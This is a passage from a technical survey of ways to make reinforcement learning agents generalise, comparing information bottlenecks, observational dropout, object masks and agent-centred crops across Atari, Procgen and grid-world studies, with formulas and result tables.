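where $I(O;Z)$ is the mutual information between observation and code, and $\beta$ sets the price of information. The encoder adds random noise to the code, so $p(z\mid o)$ is the distribution of codes for one observation and $p(z)$ is the distribution over all observations. The mutual information is then

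$$I(O;Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid o)}{p(z)}\right].$$

The difficulty is $p(z)$, because computing it would require averaging over every image the agent might encounter. Designers replace it with a simple distribution $q(z)$, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$I(O;Z)=\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z\mid o)\,\|\,q(z)\bigr)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)\bigr).$$

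$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Dropping the last term therefore gives an upper bound on the information:

$$I(O;Z)\le \mathbb{E}_o\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z\mid o)\,\|\,q(z)\bigr)\right].$$

Training subtracts $\beta$ times this bound from the reward. If the code is a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, which gives these costs after conversion to bits:

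| Mean of the code | Standard deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 bits |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.5 bits |

A code that is the same random noise for every image incurs no penalty but is useless. The penalty grows as codes become more precise and differ more between images, so training favors sending only details that increase reward by more than they increase the penalty. The controller also learns to act well on slightly noisy codes, so a distractor that shifts the code by much less than its usual noise has little effect.

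The penalty also strengthens the statistical argument for fewer inputs. A code cannot contain more information about which level the agent is in than about the image, so limiting $I(O;Z)$ also limits the level information in the bound by Garcin and colleagues. With 500 training levels, the generalisation gap is at most about 5% of $D$, the range of possible total rewards, for one bit per code, and at most about 17% for ten bits. The bound covers only new levels of the same kind.

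However, the penalty does not depend on whether a cue is causal or coincidental. If the penalty limits an agent to one of the two, the agent will still use whichever was more reliable in training.

### Adding noise without spoiling the game

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues combined this penalty with PPO in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019). Noise in the code can make an agent walk into danger and end the episode before it has collected useful experience, a problem that does not arise in image classification. The noise also makes training updates less reliable.

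Their remedy, selective noise injection, switches the noise off while the agent plays and while it estimates future reward. It then updates the policy using an equal mixture of two calculations, one with noise and one without.

The first experiment was a classification task in which each training example contained two patterns that indicated the right class, but only one of them still did so in the test data. All the methods compared fitted the training examples perfectly, but the network with the information penalty relied more on the pattern that still worked, especially when there were few training examples. This is direct evidence that the penalty can make a network rely less on some shortcuts.

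In the first game, Multiroom, an agent must pass through one, two or three rooms connected by doors to reach a goal. Each episode uses a new random layout. Over 30 training runs, the agent with the penalty and selective noise solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other agents solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. The researchers did not separate training layouts from test layouts, so the result shows that the agent could learn from constantly changing levels, but not how it would handle a different kind of change.

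In Multiroom, the weakest of the four penalties tested, $\beta=10^{-6}$, worked best. Its success therefore doesn't show that an agent should use as little information as possible.

The transfer test used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. All of them used weight decay, which discourages large network weights, and data augmentation, which covered random parts of the training images with coloured rectangles. The agent with the penalty and selective noise had the highest average score on new levels over three training runs. A version that never used noise, in which the penalty only discourages large numbers in the code, did worse, so the noise seems to have contributed to the gain.

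Without weight decay and augmentation, the penalty made learning faster but did not prevent overfitting, and scores on new levels began to fall as training continued. Igl and colleagues suspect that the penalty helps the agent find general features early but does not stop it from eventually memorising the training levels.

### Paying only for surprises

In the method above, the agent pays for each observation separately. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, let it save information by predicting what comes next. The agent learns a model $m$ that predicts its next code from its current code and action. Its reward becomes

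$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\lambda\left[\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})-\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. If the model predicts the next code well, the two terms nearly cancel and the observation costs little. Training adjusts the price $\lambda$ automatically to keep the agent within a chosen budget.

The agent can also lower its information penalty by behaving more predictably. In two simulated driving tasks, agents with a tight information budget overtook fewer cars and left a larger gap to the car in front. Overtaking requires precise information about other cars, whereas following at a distance does not.

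In Walker, which simulates a two-legged robot, the agent that predicted its own code scored 3,562 with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation. An agent with the ordinary penalty and a recurrent network scored 1,978 with the same budget, and agents with the ordinary penalty alone scored about 530. Predicting its own code evidently helps an agent score much higher when it has very little information.

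Eysenbach and colleagues then changed the conditions after training:

- They removed observations at random. All the agents did similarly well with nothing missing, but the predictive agent did better than the others when many observations were missing, although it had never trained with gaps.
- They made small changes designed to do the most harm, either to the state of a four-legged robot or to what it observed. Agents with tight budgets coped better. When the robot used three or more bits per observation, changes to its state flipped it over.
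- They made the robot heavier or the ground more slippery. The compressed agents again kept more of their score than an uncompressed one.

These tests come closer to a matched comparison than most, because the researchers could vary the budget within one method. But the robots received joint positions and velocities, not images, so they had no visual distractors to ignore. The results are therefore stronger evidence of robustness to gaps, errors and altered physics than of robustness to visual distractors. The researchers acknowledge that agents with a small budget often score lower on the training task.

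An agent that relies only on its predictions, with no further observations, provably loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ in expected reward compared with its normal play, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward and $C$ is the information used over a whole episode. If rewards are positive, this bound guarantees nothing once $C$ reaches 2 nats (about 2.9 bits), because the agent cannot lose more than $R_{\max}$ anyway. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches that limit in about ten steps. The measured robustness therefore goes well beyond what the bound can explain.

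Prediction may also have a drawback for transfer. The colour of a background that stays the same throughout a level is easy to predict, so including it in the code adds little to the penalty after the first step. An agent penalised for each observation separately would be penalised for including the colour at every step. The predictive penalty may therefore do less to discourage an agent from recognising a level by its scenery. Eysenbach and colleagues do not test this.

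*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides further evidence on altered physics. The penalty on information grew gradually during training so that the agents could keep a working policy. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the trained policy worked with physical parameters more than ten times as large as those in training. Agents trained with the penalty also generalised better in mazes and with simulated robots.

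### Hiding most frames

An agent can also receive less information by looking less often. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) gave an agent the real observation at each step with probability $p$, and otherwise an observation that its internal model had generated from the previous one. They call this observational dropout. The agent received no indication of which observations were real, and the model was trained only to help the agent play, not to predict accurately.

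In a harder version of the pole task, the agent had to swing the pole up first. The agent still solved the task when it saw only 10% of the real observations. With 5%, it succeeded about half the time.

The researchers also trained new policies entirely inside the learned models and moved them to the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. The models that produced these policies came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of real observations. Agents that saw more had little need for a good model and did not learn one. For training policies this way, the learned models worked better than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict, but no better than one ten times as wide.

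This is transfer from an imperfect imitation of a task to the task itself. Freeman and colleagues do not test the pole agent with altered scenery, and its observations were positions and speeds, not images. The design would protect against a distractor in an image only by chance. With $p=10\%$, an agent would miss 90% of one-frame flashes, but it would also miss 90% of one-frame warnings of danger. If it saw a flash, its model might carry it forward for an average of nine more steps before the next real observation.

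### Limiting information compared with limiting area

Even a small window of 20 by 20 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can carry up to 3,200 bits. A code limited to one bit can still depend on any pixel on the screen. Limiting the size of the window therefore protects against different changes than limiting the number of bits.

| Change after training | Limit on area | Limit on information |
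|---|---|---|
| A decoration where the agent never looks | No effect if the agent selects before reading | Can alter the code |
| Faint noise across the screen | Enters wherever the agent looks | Little effect if it shifts the code by less than the code's own noise |
| A recoloured ball in view | Reaches the controller unless it receives only positions | Little effect if the encoder has learned to discard colour |
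| Missing frames | No protection from the window itself | Some protection if the agent has learned to predict its code |

The most serious weakness of an information penalty is that it does not discourage the encoder from depending on things that never vary in training. The mutual information measures how much the code reveals about differences between training images. If the floor of a Doom room always has the same texture, the texture carries no information, so depending on it does not increase the penalty. When the floor starts to move, the code can change in ways that the controller has never encountered. The penalty applied only to training images, so it does not limit these changes. The world model in the AttentionAgent tests showed a similar weakness when black bars disrupted its short code.

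A designer who knows that the floor is irrelevant could prevent this by blanking it out. Varying the floor's texture during training could also help, because the texture would then carry information and the penalty would train the encoder to discard it. This may be part of why Igl and colleagues' penalty worked best in CoinRun when random coloured rectangles covered parts of the training images.

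## Object masks and agent-centred crops

Object masks and crops around the player's figure limit what the agent sees, using rules that a designer sets before training. The agent does not learn these rules, so misleading rewards in training cannot corrupt them. The risk is instead that the designer removes something the agent turns out to need.

### Masks that keep less and less

The main evidence on masks comes from the Atari tests by Blüml and colleagues, who call their method OCCAM, short for Object-Centric Attention via Masking. They trained PPO agents on 12 games and varied the input. Let $o(u)$ be the brightness of pixel $u$, and let $m(u)$ be 1 inside the bounding box of any detected object and 0 elsewhere. For objects of class $k$, such as ghosts or cars, $m_k(u)$ does the same. The six inputs were then:

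- Ordinary frames, $o(u)$, in grey.
- Object masks, $m(u)\,o(u)$. Objects keep their appearance, and the background is black.
- Binary masks, $m(u)$. Every object becomes a white rectangle.
- Class masks, $\sum_k c_k m_k(u)$. Every object becomes a rectangle in the shade $c_k$ of its class.
- Planes, $m_1(u),\dots,m_K(u)$. Each class gets a separate black-and-white picture.
- A symbolic vector, which replaces the picture with a list of object properties such as position and size.

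The formulas indicate which changes each mask can hide. New scenery changes $o$ only where $m$ is 0, so it affects none of the masks. If the detector still finds a recoloured object, the new colour changes the object mask but not the binary masks, class masks or planes.

Agents trained on object masks can be compared directly with agents trained on ordinary frames, because both received the usual stack of four frames, used the same network and trained for 40 million frames, with three training runs per game. The other inputs are harder to compare. With five classes, planes contain 141,120 numbers per step instead of 28,224. The symbolic vector covers two frames instead of four and needs a different type of network.

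### How HackAtari changes a game

The altered games come from HackAtari, which had more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games by 2025. The original source code is not public, so HackAtari changes a game as it runs by overwriting values in the console's memory, which might hold the colour of a paddle or the position of an enemy. Delfosse and colleagues later rewrote such games from scratch in JAXtari so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

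Blüml and colleagues sorted their variants into visual changes and changes to the game's logic. Most of the visual changes repaint or redraw objects that matter to the player, and the invariance argument gives no reason to expect object masks to help with those. Object masks should help most when the scenery changes, which the variants seldom test.

### Results when objects look different

Each cell gives the score in the original game and then in the altered one, averaged over the middle half of the test episodes.

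| Change | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Symbolic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red and blue boxers | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Riverraid: second colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
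| Freeway: black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 32 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 449 → 439 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |

Agents with binary masks, class masks or planes achieved 96% to 107% of their original scores in all the recolouring tests and when the Amidar player became a roller. The formulas predict this, since none of these inputs contains the objects' colours or shapes.

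Agents trained with object masks had more mixed results. They did much better than agents with ordinary frames in Boxing, Breakout and Riverraid, but both groups lost about a third of their score in Freeway when the cars were black. Removing colour from the objects therefore protected agents more reliably than removing the background.

Surprisingly, blanking the background helped when the objects had changed. Contrast may be part of the reason. In a greyscale image, a red boxer can be nearly as bright as the ring behind him, but he would still stand out against black. Blüml and colleagues did not test this. A simple test would be to repaint the background in one plain shade, without a detector, and see how much of the benefit remains.

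A mask can make an agent more fragile, as the pigs in Amidar show. Agents with ordinary frames scored almost the same as before, but agents with planes lost four fifths of their score. This is probably because the detector assigns pigs to a different class from the usual enemies, so they do not appear in the plane where the agent has learned to look for danger. Binary masks avoid this problem because they do not distinguish between classes.

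### A detector that may read the game's memory

The masks can only be as reliable as the program that detects the objects. Blüml and colleagues used the detector *OCAtari* (2023), which can either search the image for each object's known colours in the places where it normally appears or read the objects' positions from the console's memory.

The scores suggest that the second method was used, with positions read from memory. A detector that identifies the paddle by its usual colour would probably miss a red one, yet agents with binary masks lost only 3% of their score in recoloured Breakout. If the positions did come from memory, recolouring could not have affected the selector, because it does not change an object's stored position. The visual tests would then measure how well an agent plays with a nearly perfect detector. They would not show whether an agent that had to find the objects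 in the image would cope as well.

Other detectors would fail in different ways. Blüml and colleagues mention optical flow, which finds objects by their movement and can miss those that stand still, so it might lose the cars in the version of Freeway where traffic stops. They also mention general-purpose image detectors, which could fail on a game's unusual drawings. Repeating the recolouring tests with such a detector would show how much of the robustness remains.

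The designer of a mask must also decide what counts as an object. *OCAtari* has a setting that leaves out on-screen displays such as the score. A mask that kept the score display would preserve the kind of cue that misled the Sonic agents, even if it removed all the scenery.

### The Pong shortcut

Pong has almost no scenery to remove, but it has a well-known shortcut, which is that an agent can return the ball by copying the computer-controlled opponent. The opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height.

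HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variant breaks the link between the opponent's height and the ball's. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's new height with its previous one, so the opponent stays still. Suppose the ball leaves the opponent at height 40 and reaches the agent at height 100. In the normal game, the opponent would have moved to about 100 by then, but the lazy opponent is still at 40, so an agent that copies its height misses the ball. This version is unlikely to be harder for a person, and according to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work found that agents trained in it do as well as those trained in the normal game.

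All six kinds of agent won the normal game 21–0. The table gives their average lead over the lazy opponent, with negative numbers for defeats. In one test, the game carried out every action the agent chose. In the other, it repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, as it had during training.

| Input | Chosen actions only | With repeated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | −4.4 | −7.1 |
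| Object masks | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| Symbolic vector | −21.0 | −19.3 |

The symbolic vector is the most compressed input, and the agents that received it did worst, losing every point in the first test. They also lost nearly every point when the program made the opponent invisible, while agents with any of the four masks still won 21–0. Giving an agent less information evidently does not prevent it from using a shortcut, since the vector removes all the scenery but still gives the opponent's position as plainly as the ball's.

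The masks also leave the opponent visible, so they must have helped by changing what the agents learned to use, not by hiding the misleading cue. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network contributed, because its filters process small areas of the image, and the ball touches the agent's own paddle while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. But the agents trained on ordinary frames had the same kind of network and still relied on the shortcut. Perhaps the black background made the small ball easier to detect, which would fit the finding that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract.

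Chance may also have played a large part. The 95% interval runs from −2 to 20 for binary masks and from −1 to 20 for planes, so some training runs probably produced agents that followed the ball, while others produced agents that followed the opponent. Three runs per input are too few to rank the masks. Object masks led in the first test, but planes led in the second, when the game repeated actions.

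An agent can also avoid the shortcut without a mask. C51, which like QR-DQN predicts a range of possible rewards, beat the lazy opponent by 18 points with ordinary frames. This robustness was fragile, because C51's lead fell to about 1 point with repeated actions.

### Results when layouts or rules change

Masks did not give similar protection in other games with new layouts or rules.

| Change | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Symbolic vector |
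|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stop at the edge | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 5 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 4,549 → 384 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
| Riverraid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 543 → 579 | 906 → 484 | 912 → 705 | 802 → 318 | 988 → 798 | 378 → 398 |

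Riverraid is the clearest example of a mask removing something important. The player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the banks, which the masks remove as background. In the normal game, agents with masks still scored as well as those with ordinary frames. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. It probably uses the ships and fuel tanks as landmarks for locating the next bend.

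When HackAtari straightened the river, agents with masks kept only 33% to 37% of their score, while those with ordinary frames kept 85%. A DQN agent with ordinary frames improved from 8,987 to 13,066, as expected in an easier game. The masks hid the river banks, but a designer could not have known this was a problem from scores in the original game, and would have concluded that the banks did not matter.

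The masks also remove the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, but seeing the walls did not help agents in the second maze, where no kind of agent kept more than about 9% of its score. Agents with planes scored highest in the original maze but kept less than 4% of their score in the second, so they had apparently learned the original maze very well. An agent that has played in only one maze has little need to learn what walls mean in general.

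All six kinds of agent did badly on the empty road in Freeway, but the cause may be their training rather than their vision. In a second 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues, PPO agents that saw ordinary frames and trained for 200 million frames instead of 40 million scored 39 on the empty road and 31 in normal traffic.

Delfosse and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Blüml and others that combines ordinary pixels with object-centred inputs. This could let an agent see the riverbanks again, but it would also restore whatever else the mask had removed, so the agent would again have to learn what to ignore.

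### Simpler games, people and larger networks

The second study, in which IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 altered games, mainly aimed to find out whether agents fail because the altered games are harder. About 130 people each played one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 and the altered version for 15. Average scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games, but fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

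The altered games were therefore mostly no harder for people. The comparison still favours people, because they always played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could learn during their 15 minutes of play in it, while the agents could not change their weights. The researchers also chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly in them, so the results do not show how often agents fail in altered games generally.

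Agents that received objects instead of ordinary frames again coped well with new colours and badly with most changes to the rules. The best were SCoBots, which use decision trees to choose actions from object properties and lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. An agent that received a similar list of properties had failed completely against the lazy opponent in Pong, so the way a controller uses its input may matter as much as the input itself. Comparisons with the PPO agents are less reliable in this study than in the OCCAM tests, because the agents with masks trained for 40 million frames and the PPO agents for 200 million.

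Among agents that saw the full screen, the network also made a large difference. When HackAtari moved the fish in Fishing Derby to different sides, PPO's score fell from 41 to −98, but IMPALA's fell only from 34 to 27. When the boxers in Boxing swapped positions, IMPALA still scored 94, while PPO fell from 99 to 57. Recolouring the boxers, however, reduced IMPALA's score from 94 to −3. Agents with masks, by contrast, coped with new colours but often not with new layouts.

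### Masks that the agent learns

A mask can be learned without a designer or a detector specifying what counts as an object. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tests learned masks on eight Procgen games. The agents played levels they had not seen in training, and each score is an average over ten training runs.

| Game | Convolutional network | Attention without a mask | Input masked attention | Sparse masked attention |
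|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.4 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| StarPilot | 42.6 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 46.4 |
| CoinRun | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Maze | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The sparse version outscored attention without a mask in all eight games and outscored the convolutional network in seven. The input-masked version beat unmasked attention in only four, no better than chance. Whether a mask helps therefore depends on where in the network it acts. The test levels differ from the training levels in layout but come from the same generator, so the results don't show how well the masks would work with recoloured objects or an unfamiliar kind of background.

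### What centring does and what cropping does

A crop around the player's figure hides everything beyond a certain distance and keeps the figure in the middle of the picture. Only the first change is a visual bottleneck, because the program can give the agent a centred view of the whole scene by shifting the picture and filling the gaps with black.

Each change can simplify learning by reducing the number of possible pictures. Suppose a room has 9 by 9 squares, with the player on one and a key on another. From a fixed viewpoint, there are $81\times 80=6{,}480$ possible pictures. If the player is always in the centre, only the key's position relative to the player matters. The key can be up to eight squares away in each direction, which gives $17^2-1=288$ pictures, ignoring the walls. If the program also crops the view to 5 by 5 squares, the key is either in one of 24 places or out of sight,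 which gives 25 pictures.

Centring the view keeps everything the agent needs to reach the key, and an agent that learns to approach a key two squares to its right can use the same rule anywhere in the room. Cropping the view reduces the number of different pictures further, but the agent then has nothing to guide it when the key is outside the crop.

### Rotation, translation and cropping in arcade games

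Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested these three changes to the game picture separately. Translation centres the picture on the player's figure. Rotation turns the picture so that the figure always faces up, and the program turns the agent's chosen action back before carrying it out. Cropping keeps only the area around the figure, so it always includes translation.

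They trained A2C agents on simple two-dimensional games:

- In Zelda, the agent must take a key to a door while avoiding enemies. It trained on 5 levels and played 45 others.
- Simple Zelda has no enemies or walls. The key and door were always to the left of the starting point in training and always to the right in the test.
- In Solarfox, the agent steers a spaceship that never stops moving and collects diamonds. It trained on 5 levels and played 50 computer-generated ones.

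The table gives the percentage of test games won, averaged over three trained agents.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 55.1 |
| Cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 |
| Cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 |

Comparing a centred view with a cropped one shows the effect of hiding the surroundings. In Solarfox without rotation, centring raised the win rate by 37 points, and cropping added only about 5 more. In Zelda with rotation, centring had no measurable effect, but cropping raised the win rate from 0.9% to 22.0%. In Simple Zelda, rotation mattered most, because after the agent turns, a key on the right looks like a key on the left.

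Ye and colleagues suggest that a small area around the player looks similar in many levels, so a policy that relies on that area is more likely to work in other levels. With only five training levels, an agent that sees the whole map can easily memorise each one. The crop made training slightly harder. When the view was also rotated, the win rate on Zelda's training levels fell from 75% to 66%.

However, cropping may also have changed the scale of objects. If the program shrank every view to the 84 by 84 pixels that the agents received, a centred view of the whole level, with its black padding, would show each object much smaller than a crop would. The gain in Zelda could then come partly from sharper objects. Cropping the view and padding it back to the size of the full centred image would separate the effect of scale from that of restricted vision.

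The benefits did not extend to a fourth game, Boulderdash, in which the agent must collect ten diamonds before leaving. No version won more than 1% of its test levels, but the agents also won at most 30% of their training games, so they had little skill to transfer. Ye and colleagues think the agents could not tell how many diamonds they had collected. They also warn that a crop can fail when distant events matter, such as an enemy growing stronger out of sight.

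Even with the rotated crop, agents in early tests on Simple Zelda kept going left as they had in training, although the view should not have shown which way was left. Ye and colleagues found that the agents were reading the direction from the pixels of the player's own rotated figure, which any crop centred on the player would include. Replacing the figure with a plain square improved test results in every experiment. Replacing all the other objects with squares as well brought no further gain.

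As with the Atari masks, the selector relied on outside information. The program took the player's position from the game engine, so the crop was always in the right place. If an agent had to find its figure in the image, recolouring the figure could make it misplace the crop. The tests did not check this, because they used new levels with familiar graphics. They also did not include decorations that stay outside the crop, the change that a correctly placed crop is guaranteed to protect against.

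### First-person views and a control that hides nothing

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, better isolated the effect of centring. Their agents followed written instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In training, the agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of those on the bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed in a room that looked the same, so it measured whether the agents could combine familiar actions and objects in new ways.

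The researchers built the task both as a three-dimensional room seen from the agent's position and as a 9-by-9 grid seen from above. They trained five agents on each version.

| View | Success in training | Success with new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| From above, fixed | 99% | 40% |
| From above, centred, 5 by 5 squares | 93% | 60% |
| First person, three-dimensional | 99% | 63% |
| From above, centred, whole room always visible | not reported | 64% |

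The small centred view accounts for most of the advantage of the first-person room over the fixed view. Hill and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from keeping the agent in the same place in the picture, not from hiding part of the room. In the version shown in the last row, the window was twice as large as the room, so nothing was ever out of sight, but the agents still did as well as with the crop.

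The two studies differ on whether hiding the surroundings helps beyond centring the view, perhaps because they used different numbers of layouts. Ye and colleagues trained their Zelda agents on five fixed levels, which an agent with a full view could memorise. In the room, the objects' positions changed between episodes. With no fixed map to learn, a crop had less memorisation to prevent. Training Zelda agents on many more levels, with and without the crop, would test this explanation. If it is right, the crop's advantage should shrink as the number of levels grows.

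The first-person view may also help for a reason that has little to do with restriction, which is that a moving agent sees each object from many distances and angles. Hill and colleagues compared a moving agent with a classifier that had almost the same network but saw only the first image of each episode. Both had to pick the object that matched a description, such as "red ball", when the combination of colour and shape was new to them. The moving agent was right every time and the classifier 80% of the time. The researchers liken the extra views to data augmentation.

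Centring can also work without an image. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces absolute representations with relative ones for agents that receive lists of objects. It trains agents on 13 Atari games, with five runs for each method, and tests them on HackAtari variants. Comparing absolute and relative positions for the same set of objects can separate the effect of changing the viewpoint from the effect of removing information.
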